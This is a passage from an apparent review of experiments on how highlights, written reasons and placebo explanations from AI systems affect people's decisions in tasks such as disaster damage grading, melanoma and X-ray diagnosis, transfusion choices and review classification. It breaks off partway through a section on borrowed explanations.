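The obvious alternative to highlights alone is to give the reason, and people often offer a cause when asked to explain a judgement. In *Characterizing Human Explanation Strategies to Inform the Design of Explainable AI* (Shin, Holstein and colleagues, 2021), 60 online workers examined satellite images taken before and after natural disasters. They marked the damaged building, graded the damage and wrote an explanation meant to convince other people.

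Some workers wrote causal stories, reasoning either from a cause to damage or from damage to a cause. One took signs of flooding as evidence that a building was damaged. Another took roof damage as evidence that "probably a hurricane came and hit it". Direct comparisons of the two images were more common. In 77 of the 600 assessments, workers gave no explanation, although the task called for one.

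Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, then presented some of these explanations to 60 other people as the work of an AI. They compared causal stories with three other types of explanation, which described the changes between the images, the extent of damage to the building, or the number of buildings affected. Participants graded the damage and placed a pin on the damaged spot five times for each pair of images, as more information appeared:

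1. the images alone
2. the AI's damage grade
3. a mark on the place that the AI had supposedly identified
4. a short written note on the mark
5. an overall explanation of the grade

This order makes it possible to see what people do with an unexplained mark before they read any reason for it.

When the AI's grade was wrong, causal stories protected people from the mistake better than any other explanation did. Between the second and fifth stages, people who read a causal story became more accurate relative to the other groups, who tended to move towards the AI's wrong grade. Most of the improvement came at the fourth stage, when the written notes appeared. One participant disagreed with the AI's reasoning and wrote that "it convinced me that my initial assessment was correct". A bad reason can thus be useful, because readers can see what is wrong with it much more easily than they can with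 a highlight alone.

When the AI gave the right grade but marked the wrong place, people who read causal explanations moved their pins away from the true damage more than people who read about changes in the images or the extent of the damage. Morrison and colleagues conclude that causal explanations may lead to "incorrect rationalizations", in which people connect a correct grade with features of the wrong spot.

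The timing does not fit this conclusion. Accuracy in placing the pin fell sharply at the third stage, when participants had seen the mark but had not yet read the causal story, so the story can't have caused the fall. The mark alone misled people, and their confidence rose as they followed it. They may have told themselves why the marked spot looked damaged, or they may simply have assumed that an AI that gave the right grade had also marked the right place. Morrison and colleagues infer the rationalisation from where people put their pins.

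The design also weakens the favourable result. Only 15 people saw each type of explanation in a given situation, and all 15 saw it with the same pair of images. When the AI's grade was wrong, the causal story accompanied a wildfire in Santa Rosa, while the other explanations accompanied floods and a hurricane. Perhaps the mistake was easier to spot in the wildfire images, or that story was unusually weak. The jump in accuracy when the notes appeared suggests that the text played a part, but only an experiment that pairs every type of explanation with the same images could show that causal stories in general have this effect. Asking participants in that experiment, at the third stage, why they thought the marked building was damaged would also show which of them had already invented a reason.

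## Clinical experiments with highlights and written reasons

Doctors know much more about their task than the online workers in most of the studies so far. According to the theory of Chen and colleagues, this knowledge should help them both use a highlight to catch an AI's mistakes and notice a bad reason. Four experiments published between 2024 and 2026 tested this with doctors, and two also included medical students or members of the public. All four measured decisions made with the AI's help. None tested whether people later did better on new cases without it, so they provide no evidence about task learning.

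### How far clinicians move towards the advice

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) had 63 surgeons and physicians make decisions about blood products for surgical patients before and after seeing an AI's advice. The advice came in three forms: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with a SHAP chart and a written clinical explanation. Each clinician used all three forms, with six case descriptions for each.

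The outcome of most interest is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first answer to the AI's advice that the person moves after seeing it. The usual formula is:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's advice − first answer)

In a made-up example, a surgeon plans to order 2 units of red blood cells, the AI recommends 6, and she settles on 5. Her weight of advice is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. Ignoring the AI would give 0, and fully adopting its advice would give 1. If she had first planned to order 6, the weight would be undefined because the denominator would be zero.

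The formula doesn't include the right answer. If this patient needed only 2 units, the surgeon moved three-quarters of the way towards a wrong answer, and her score is still 0.75.

The averages in the transfusion study were:

| Clinicians | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Faculty (11) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
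| Fellows (9) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (43) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Medical departments (24) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Surgical departments (20) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Emergency department (14) | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

(The overall averages and the group sizes follow from the study's subgroup figures. Five clinicians worked in other departments.)

The faculty, the most senior doctors, gave the bare result the least weight. With the written explanation, they moved as far towards the AI as the residents, who were still in training. The differences among the three forms were not significant for the fellows or the surgical departments, though both groups were small. Clinicians in the surgical departments rated the AI much more trustworthy when it came with explanations, and their ratings rose at least as much as those in the medical departments. Yet their decisions moved only slightly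 further towards the advice, so higher trust did not reliably mean greater acceptance.

The study compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, so it shows that a written clinical explanation persuades doctors, but not that it improves their decisions. The faculty's increase from 0.34 to 0.73 would be an improvement if the AI was nearly always right and they had been too sceptical, but dangerous if the AI was often wrong.

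It is also unclear why the clinical explanation persuaded doctors. It gave them more to read on top of the chart, and no group had a placebo explanation of the same length. Some of the effect may come from the format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another attribution method, using healthcare examples with members of the public and medical students. At first, participants seemed to find the other method easier to understand and more trustworthy. But when the researchers took format into account, only its text version beat the SHAP chart, which suggests that people mainly preferred text.

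Some doctors may not know how to read a SHAP chart. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with professionals who treat heart disease, most liked the charts, but one admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Another approved of a chart because its top-ranked feature was the blood marker they would have chosen. A doctor who judges explanations this way will approve of a chart that ranks a familiar feature highest, even when the prediction is wrong.

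### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers two experiments. The researchers measured accuracy and made sure that the AI was sometimes wrong. It is the preprint of a paper published in Nature Medicine in August 2026 under a different title.

In the experiment with the public, 623 people judged whether photographs showed a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10 of them. The researchers assigned people at random to one of four kinds of help:

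- the AI's prediction with its level of confidence
- a heat map that coloured the parts of the image that had contributed most to the prediction
- three similar images, all with the diagnosis that the AI had predicted
- written reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images

The researchers sent GPT-4V a diagnosis predicted by a separate image classifier and asked it only to explain that prediction. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's calculation, so its reasons were claims about the picture and about medicine. When the classifier was wrong, its explanations supported the wrong diagnosis. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the mistake by writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely made up clinical signs and more often cited signs that were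 only partly present or hard to see.

Without AI, people were right about 70% of the time, and with it about 76%. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Help | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

People who saw the heat map gained only about a point more from right predictions, and lost only about a point more from wrong ones, than people who saw just the prediction. Written reasons increased both the gains and the losses. Xu and colleagues report that the loss from wrong predictions, relative to the gain from right ones, was significantly greater with written reasons than with the prediction alone (p = 0.035). The differences in overall gain were not significant.

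Written reasons came out ahead on average because the AI was usually right. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then:

average change = p × (gain when right) − (1 − p) × (loss when wrong)

With p = 10/12, the formula gives about +7.7 points for written reasons, as in the table. If the AI had been right only half of the time, written reasons would have lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points, and the bare prediction would have lowered it by 3.0. The two would have the same effect if the AI were right about 58% of the time. This assumes that people would respond the same way to a worse AI, which they might not if they noticed its mistakes.

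Lay people were also poor at telling good reasons from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people given written reasons still did about 12 points better than those given heat maps and 9 points better than those given similar images. Following a poor argument helped them here because the diagnosis was correct, but people may also follow an equally poor argument to a wrong diagnosis. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the research, reports that people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

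### Physicians with a harder task

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder test. For each of 12 images, the physicians had to type in up to three possible diagnoses instead of choosing between two options. The AI's average accuracy was about 79%. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by about 21 percentage points.

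Physicians who saw only the prediction gained 25.8 points, while those who also saw written reasons gained 17.7, the least of any group. The 8-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), though Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. A safer conclusion is that the experiment found no sign that written reasons made physicians more accurate.

When the AI was wrong, no kind of help changed the physicians' accuracy much. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that experts can resist an AI's errors. They suggest that physicians check the explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas laypeople use it to form an opinion.

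This account makes sense, but the physicians' unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence for it than it looks. If their unaided accuracy was also about 11.5% on the images that the AI got wrong, it could have dropped by at most about 11.5 points, even if every physician had copied the AI. Switching from one wrong diagnosis to another would not have lowered it at all. The lay people were right about 70% of the time without help, so their accuracy could drop much more. To show that physicians resist bad advice, the researchers would need to report how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

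Xu and colleagues tried to rule out task difficulty as an explanation by giving the same images to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This supports the idea that expertise protects people. However, part of the comparison counts "deferential" participants, whose only correct answers were on images that the AI also got right. A student who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose the few images it got wrong would also count as deferential, so the definition partly measures lack of skill. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice (66% versus 73%).

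Written reasons had one apparent benefit for physicians. Their confidence followed their accuracy more closely with written reasons (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08), and this held even when the AI was wrong. This could be useful even if the first diagnosis is no more accurate, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can order a test or ask a colleague. For lay people, written reasons weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

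### Showing the advice before or after a first judgement

The researchers also varied when people saw the AI's help. In half of the conditions, people judged each image on their own before seeing the help. In the other half, they saw the help at once, then the researchers hid it and asked them to reconsider.

Final accuracy was almost the same whether participants saw the AI's diagnosis before or after making their own. The difference was half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, and neither was significant. Xu and colleagues nevertheless state in the abstract that showing the AI's diagnosis first led to worse results when it was wrong, and they recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

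Their main evidence is again the count of deferential participants. Among lay people, showing the AI first raised the share by 8.4 points on average, but the increase was not significant for any kind of help. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those given written reasons. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, presents this as the weak point in doctors' resistance. But if the 153 physicians were spread evenly over the eight combinations of help and order, each combination had about 19 people, and a 19-point increase is about four people.

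Asking for a first judgement takes little effort and may still be wise, particularly when doctors have a legal duty to oversee an AI, but the experiment doesn't establish how much it helps.

### Text, heat maps and both on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, so they knew enough to disagree with the AI but were not so expert that they would ignore it. Each of the 85 participants judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four kinds of help: the AI's suggestion alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. The suggestion was always a single finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI was right in 70% of cases.

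Participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same image classifier made all the predictions. The written explanations came from a language component trained on real radiology reports. It received the image and the predicted finding, and wrote a sentence linking the finding to what was visible. So in this experiment, too, the AI made its prediction before it wrote the reasons.

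Averaged over all cases, people's accuracy did not differ significantly among the four kinds of help. But when the AI was wrong, people with only a written explanation were right less often than people with a heat map (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3 points). Written explanations alone also made people agree with the AI more often overall, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% for the other kinds of help.

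Kayser and colleagues then looked at how correct the explanations were. Three radiologists rated how much of the medical information in each one was true. This differs from faithfulness, because a sentence can describe an X-ray correctly without describing what the model did. It also differs from the correctness of the AI's suggestion. An explanation might point to a real shadow in the lung, for example, but attribute it to bleeding when the cause is something else. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating and gave the four combinations names:

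| AI's suggestion | More correct explanation | Less correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Convincing | Confusing |
| Wrong | Misleading | Revealing |

When the explanation convincingly supported a good suggestion or exposed a bad one, people who saw both text and a heat map were right 6.3 percentage points more often than people with no explanation, 7.1 points more often than those with text alone and 4.5 points more often than those with a heat map alone.

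Confusing and misleading explanations had the opposite effect. People did 4.9 points worse with heat maps than with no explanation, and 3.9 points worse with both text and a heat map, though the second difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Explanations could mislead even when their reasons were true. When the AI was wrong but the text was comparatively correct, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw no explanation.

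People who saw only text explanations were less sensitive to how correct those explanations were. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, they did better than people who saw heat maps or both, because they kept agreeing with the AI. A heat map in an odd place seems to work as a warning. When participants correctly rejected the AI's suggestion, they found less correct heat maps more useful, but this pattern did not hold for text.

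Combining text and heat map helped when the explanation suited the AI's suggestion, but doctors can't know whether an explanation is convincing or misleading without already knowing the diagnosis. Over all cases, the effects of helpful and harmful explanations cancelled out. Kayser and colleagues also chose cases to cover the whole range of explanation ratings evenly, so the mix may differ from that in a hospital. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, some effects were no longer significant, but the combination's benefit when the explanation suited the suggestion remained.

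Participants, however, ranked the AI with text alone highest on average and the AI with heat maps lowest, below the one with no explanation. They also guessed that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both made the same predictions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2024), dermatologists' trust and confidence were higher with a system that combined text with marked regions than with an AI that gave no explanation. The chest X-ray results suggest that such ratings may not indicate better decisions.

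Marks on an image can help when the AI's advice is correct. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reported on a 2023 experiment in which physicians diagnosed X-rays more accurately when a mark showed the area on which the AI based its prediction. The experiment used only correct advice, so it did not test the effect of marks when the AI is wrong. Kayser and colleagues mention a study of lung nodules in which marking the location did not improve performance.

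### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest support for written reasons. (The earlier experiment with wrong reasons about buildings was by Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues.) The radiology trial recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience. Each typed a diagnosis for 20 patients, based on a short description and one or two scans per patient, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The trial ran in late 2025, but the help came from GPT-4, by then an old model.

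The researchers assigned the radiologists at random to four groups. The table shows how often GPT-4's own answer was right in each group, and how the radiologists scored relative to those without AI:

| Help | Radiologists | GPT-4's accuracy | Average length of text | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – | – |
| Standard output | 24 | 75% | 63 words | 5.0 points |
| List of five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 30 | 65% for the top diagnosis, 80% for the list | 209 words | 2.5 points |
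| Step-by-step reasons | 23 | 80% | 189 words | 12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw the standard output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2 points, p = 0.04). The trial had no group with highlights, so it can't show whether reasons work better than a heat map. The standard output could also include some explanation. The published example links several of the patient's findings to cancer, and the average output, at 63 words, was long enough for at least a brief explanation. The trial therefore compared a full explanation with little or no explanation.

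Length alone does not explain the result, because the lists of diagnoses were the longest texts and helped least. These lists contained reasons, so the trial does not show that every kind of reason is better than none.

A more serious problem is that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations. The step-by-step output was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the standard output. If every radiologist had copied the AI, this difference alone would have produced a 5-percentage-point gap in accuracy.

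Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects, with mixed results. In a regression that controlled for whether each AI diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the standard group (p = 0.016). They also compared the groups on only those cases in which the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in every group or wrong in every group. Radiologists with step-by-step reasons were right in 94.0% of these cases, those with lists in 95.8% and those with the standard output in 89.6%, and step-by-step reasons had no significant effect. They point out that this check excludes the cases in which the AI's help mattered most, but those are also the cases in which some groups got better help than others.

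Another check adjusted for the time radiologists took, the length of the AI's texts and how much the radiologists wrote. The advantage of step-by-step reasons over no AI shrank from 12.2 to 4.6 points but was still significant. Their advantage over the standard output shrank from 7.2 to 2.5 points, and the paper reports no test for this difference.

The smaller figure doesn't show that length caused most of the effect. Each group received its own type of text, so a statistical model can hardly separate the effect of length from the effect of type. Adjusting for time is also questionable. If reasons help because people spend longer thinking about them, the adjustment removes part of the effect the trial was meant to measure.

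Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists spot the AI's mistakes. The rates at which radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI only partly bear this out:

| AI's output | Standard output | List of diagnoses | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
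| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists with step-by-step reasons followed wrong advice much less often than those with lists, but about as often as those with the standard output, so the reasons did not make them better at catching errors than the standard output did. But the AI was right slightly more often when it gave step-by-step reasons, and radiologists who saw those reasons stuck with a right diagnosis even when its explanation contained mistakes.

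### Why the four studies seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies disappears when acceptance is separated from accuracy. The results of the transfusion study and the radiology trial seem to support written reasons, those of the chest X-ray study seem to count against them, and those of the dermatology experiments seem to do both. Written reasons made clinicians move further towards the advice on transfusions, made people agree more often with the AI about chest X-rays, and made lay people follow it more when judging moles. The same increase in agreement is a success if the outcome is acceptance, raises average accuracy if the AI is right 83% of the time, and looks like overreliance if the researchers examine only the AI's mistakes.

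The radiologists are an exception, because step-by-step reasons did not make them follow wrong advice more often than the standard output did. Their expertise may explain this, since they were specialists working in their own field, while Kayser and colleagues deliberately recruited less experienced participants for the chest X-ray study. However, the two studies also made different comparisons. The chest X-ray study compared text with a heat map or no explanation, whereas even the radiologists in the standard group had some text to read.

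The experiments also differed in how the written reasons were produced. For the moles and chest X-rays, an image classifier chose the answer, and a language model or language component then wrote reasons supporting it. Every group in each experiment used the same classifier, so differences between the groups come from the explanations. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 wrote its reasoning as part of reaching an answer, and its answers improved slightly. A hospital choosing between two ways of using GPT-4 would want to count that improvement, but it confounds the comparison of how much people learn from reasons and from highlights.

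Expertise did not make people much better at judging the reasons. Radiologists accepted correct diagnoses as readily when the step-by-step explanations were faulty as when they were sound. Doctors and students reading chest X-rays reacted less to errors in text than in heat maps. Lay people benefited from poor written reasons as long as the diagnosis was right. In all three studies, people seem to have judged the conclusion more than the argument for it.

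The dermatology and chest X-ray experiments directly compared accuracy with highlights and with written reasons. When the AI was wrong, primary care physicians' accuracy hardly changed with either, but lay people judging moles and participants reading chest X-rays did worse with written reasons than with heat maps. Adding a heat map to the text seemed to reduce this problem for chest X-rays. In the transfusion study, acceptance was highest when clinicians saw both a SHAP chart and a written explanation, but none saw the written explanation without the chart, so the study can't show whether the chart made doctors more critical of the text or gave them another reason to agree.

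## Control conditions that separate content from the mere presence of an explanation

People who get a reason also get more to read. They usually spend longer on each case, and the text may sound fluent and confident. If they do better than people who saw only a highlight, the reason may have taught them something, or the extra text may just have made them look more closely or trust the AI more. The chess and transfusion studies both had this problem. Giving some people a placebo explanation, which contains nothing useful, can separate the effect of the content from the effect of having an explanation.

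### Four groups instead of two

Suppose an experiment on product reviews marks the word "problems" as evidence for a positive review. Everyone sees this highlight, and the researchers assign people at random to one of four groups:

| Group | Text beside the highlight |
|---|---|
| Highlight only | None |
| True reason | "Buyers who mention problems are usually satisfied, because most of them write that they had none." |
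| Empty reason | "The system has marked this word because it is one of the words that it considered." |
| False reason | "Buyers who mention problems are usually satisfied, because most of them write after getting a refund." |

Each text is 16 words long. After studying some reviews, participants judge new ones without help and also predict the classifier's output, so the experiment measures both task learning and model understanding. The usual comparison of reasons with no reasons then splits into two parts:

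(true reason − highlight only) = (empty reason − highlight only) + (true reason − empty reason)

In an invented example, people score 60% with the highlight only, 63% with the empty reason and 70% with the true reason. The true reason therefore adds 10 points to the highlight-only score, three from the presence of text and seven from its content. If people given the false reason score 57%, its content lowers their score by six points compared with the empty reason.

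The test has to include reviews on which the true and false reasons lead to different answers. Both reasons suggest that "had no problems" is positive. But someone who believes the false reason, about refunds, may also take "problems since the first week" as positive, while someone who knows the true reason will not.

People may skim an uninformative sentence, so texts of equal length may not get equal reading time. Researchers can keep each text on screen for the same minimum time and record how long people spend on it. An empty reason may also make the question seem settled. People might then stop looking for a reason themselves and learn less than people who saw only the highlight.

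Such an experiment would need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each. Buçinca and colleagues found a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between two kinds of explanation in their exercise study. Detecting a difference that size takes about 144 people per group, or 576 for all four. Researchers have so far tested parts of this design and mostly measured trust or agreement with the AI instead of learning.

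### Random highlights on hotel reviews

Highlights need a placebo too, and the obvious one is random highlighting. Lai and Tan (2019) tested this in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, using the genuine and fake Chicago hotel reviews that Lai and colleagues used again a year later. Their classifier labeled 87% of held-out reviews correctly. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews after seeing three examples with the correct answers.

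The heat map shaded in blue the ten words with the largest weights, using darker shades for larger weights. It did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake". The random version shaded ten randomly chosen words. Both appeared with the classifier's prediction. People followed the prediction 78.7% of the time with the real heat map and 73.4% with the random one, a significant difference (p < 0.001), so the choice of words affected agreement. But the random map also significantly increased agreement compared with showing the prediction alone.

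More agreement was bound to improve accuracy in this task. People without help were right 51.1% of the time, which is about as good as guessing, so almost any reason to copy the classifier would have helped them. If people follow right and wrong predictions equally often, their accuracy is:

accuracy = 0.87t + 0.13(1 − t)

where t is the share of predictions they follow. With t = 0.787, the formula gives 71%. The actual accuracy with the real heat map was 72.5%, compared with 61.9% for the prediction alone. Copying more often is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the improvement, even if the map taught people nothing about fake reviews.

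People who saw the real map followed correct predictions slightly more often than wrong ones, as we would expect if the map helped them spot errors, but the difference was not significant. With the random map, the difference was significant (p = 0.015), which is hard to explain except as chance.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the experiment and estimated how much each explanation added to the accuracy of people who saw the prediction:

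| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real heat map | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Random heat map | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

By this estimate, the placebo produced about seven-tenths of the real heat map's gain. The overlap between the intervals doesn't show that the two maps worked equally well, and the reanalysis reports no direct test of the difference. Guo and colleagues had to recreate the highlights because the published data did not include them. This affects the gains less than their estimates of how much information the highlights contained, because the gains depend on what participants decided.

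They also prove a result that helps to interpret the table. Let R be the best score that an ideal decision-maker can expect from the information available. This person knows exactly how the features of a review relate to whether it is fake. If X is the review, Ŷ the prediction and Z an explanation computed from the two, then:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

In this theorem, the explanation adds nothing because it only repackages information the ideal person already has. The theorem of Chen and colleagues covers people without useful intuitions, who gain nothing because they can't judge the explanation. Real people fall somewhere between these two cases, so a real heat map can help them by making information in the review easier to use. A random map contains no such information, so its seven-point effect must come from a change in how people treated the review or the prediction.

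Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on the sentiment of book and beer reviews. Four kinds of highlight, including some made by experts, changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The highlights added little to what people could already work out from the reviews.

Other irrelevant details can also increase agreement with the classifier. Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that the classifier was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance. They still did significantly better than participants who were told nothing about its accuracy, apparently because any statement of accuracy made them trust the classifier more. When the researchers added that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement fell by about 10%, and the difference from saying nothing was no longer significant.

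Meaningless highlights don't always increase trust. In an image-classification experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019, *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*) found that people significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Most people can probably see when a mark on a picture is in the wrong place, but few know which words indicate a fake hotel review. People may therefore mistake a random highlight for a real one only when they have no strong intuitions about the features. This is only one possible explanation, because nobody compared the two tasks directly.

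### When random words do as well as selected ones

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, used random words as a control in testing the assumption, common to many highlighting methods, that the shortest sufficient highlight is easiest to understand. They built a model that selects a set share of a text, from 10% to 50%, and classifies the text from those words alone. They then asked 110 online workers to guess whether film reviews were positive or negative from either the model's selection or the same amount of randomly chosen text. The study used 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly, and no worker saw the same review twice.

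When people saw 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time with words the model selected and 63% of the time with random words. A very short selection can mislead because it removes words from their context. In one example, the model selected "life-affirming", which sounds like praise but does not reflect the reviewer's opinion.

With more text, the model's selections were better than random ones. When people saw 40% of the text, they recognised 76% of the negative reviews from the selected words and 63% from random words. For positive reviews, the figures were 85% and 79%.

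The evidence that random words did better at 10% is weak. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but their test compares how often people in the two groups answered "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right. The standard deviations they give, 0.71 and 0.54, are also too large for answers coded only as 1 and 2. A fair reading is that the shortest selections were no better than random words.

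The experiment also tested excerpts rather than ordinary highlights, because the researchers hid every word that was not selected. A reader who sees "life-affirming" highlighted in a full review can check the words around it. The model had also classified all 100 reviews correctly, so guessing its answer was the same as guessing the reviewer's opinion, and the experiment can't show whether people understood the model or the reviewer.

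### Empty reasons

In the best-known experiment on empty reasons, reported in 1978 by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, a researcher asked 120 people at a library's copying machine for permission to go first. Some people heard no reason, some heard a real one (the researcher was in a rush), and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. The usual interpretation is that the empty reason worked because it had the form of a reason.

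These figures are for a small favour, but the experiment also included a larger request, to copy 20 pages. With three wordings and two sizes of request, each combination had on average only 20 people. The experiment measured compliance, which is closer to following an AI's advice than to learning from it.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to plan a day's meals with a nutrition app for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, and it always recommended a salad for lunch. One group of ten saw no explanations, one saw empty ones and one saw real ones. Participants given empty explanations read that the app needed personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Those given real explanations read that the algorithm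 used the details to work out calorie and nutritional needs, and they also saw how certain the system was about its recommendation.

| | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

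Most people given empty explanations felt that they had understood the algorithm, even though the explanations contained nothing about it that they couldn't have guessed from the task. This result matters most for learning because researchers who ask people whether an explanation helped them understand may get the same answer for a real explanation and a placebo.

With ten people per group, the study can only suggest an effect, and Eiband and colleagues did not run significance tests. A difference as large as four salads versus none would appear about 9% of the time by chance alone. All the participants had a background in IT, so they may have been more willing than most people to accept "the algorithm" as a reason.

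The empty explanations also contained some information. One told people that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it, and three participants who turned down the salad mentioned this promise. A claim that one meal will work better is relevant even if nothing supports it, so some people may have chosen the salad because of the promise rather than the word "because". The real explanations were also longer in places. Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies compare explanations with a placebo as well as with no explanation. The placebo has to match the real text in length and make no claims about the outcome.

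### The same numbers as a chart and as text

Reasons usually come as text and highlights as colours or charts, so a comparison between them can also pick up a preference for one format. The healthcare study that compared SHAP charts with another attribution method tried to separate the two. For this study, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, used an existing calculator that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. The other method, called Occlusion-1, is simpler than SHAP. It changes one feature to the value for a healthy 40-year-old, leaves the rest alone and records the difference:

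contribution of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its healthy value)

One imaginary patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with difficulty swallowing, had an estimated risk of 31.9%. According to Occlusion-1, the swallowing problem raised this risk by 30.8 percentage points and her age raised it by 28.7. The six largest contributions add up to about 108 points, more than three times her estimated risk. Unlike SHAP values, these numbers don't have to add up to the prediction, because each includes effects that depend on the other features.

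The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP charts. Half also saw Occlusion-1 as a chart, and the other half saw it as a list of sentences. They rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it.

The clearest test of format compares the chart and the sentences for Occlusion-1, because both contain the same numbers. Members of the public rated their own understanding about one point higher with the sentences (p = 0.03). The medical students showed no such difference, and format made no significant difference to trust in either group. Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content, but only one of these four comparisons supports that.

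The sentences significantly beat the SHAP chart on perceived understanding, but the Occlusion-1 chart did not. The pattern reversed for trust among the medical students, who significantly preferred the Occlusion-1 chart to the SHAP chart but did not significantly prefer the sentences to the SHAP chart. The study had no SHAP explanation in sentences because the researchers thought they couldn't put SHAP into simple words without misrepresenting it. Their design therefore could not fully separate content from format.

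After each explanation, participants also had to choose the correct description of its percentages from four options. A typical participant's estimated chance of choosing correctly ranged from 24% to 39% across groups and methods, compared with 25% for guessing. This chance did not differ significantly between SHAP and Occlusion-1. Participants rated their understanding between 5 and 7 out of 10 on average, but most could not identify what the percentages meant.

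None of these explanations gave a reason, because the sentences only put feature attributions into words. If text alone can make people feel they understand more, then when a study compares written reasons with charts, an effect that seems to come from the reasons will sometimes come from the format.

### Explanations borrowed from another case

A simple placebo is to give each reader an explanation from a different case. It has about the same length, style and fluency as the right one but describes the wrong prediction. Lukassen and colleagues did this in one of their five experiments on written accounts of SHAP values, reported in May 2026. They collected 2,730 judgments across the five experiments, all from the two language models that had written the explanations, so the results are only a hypothesis about people.

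The language models judged how large the error was in a forecast of a week's electricity use, choosing from four ranges. They always saw the SHAP values and statistics on the forecasting model's past accuracy. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5:

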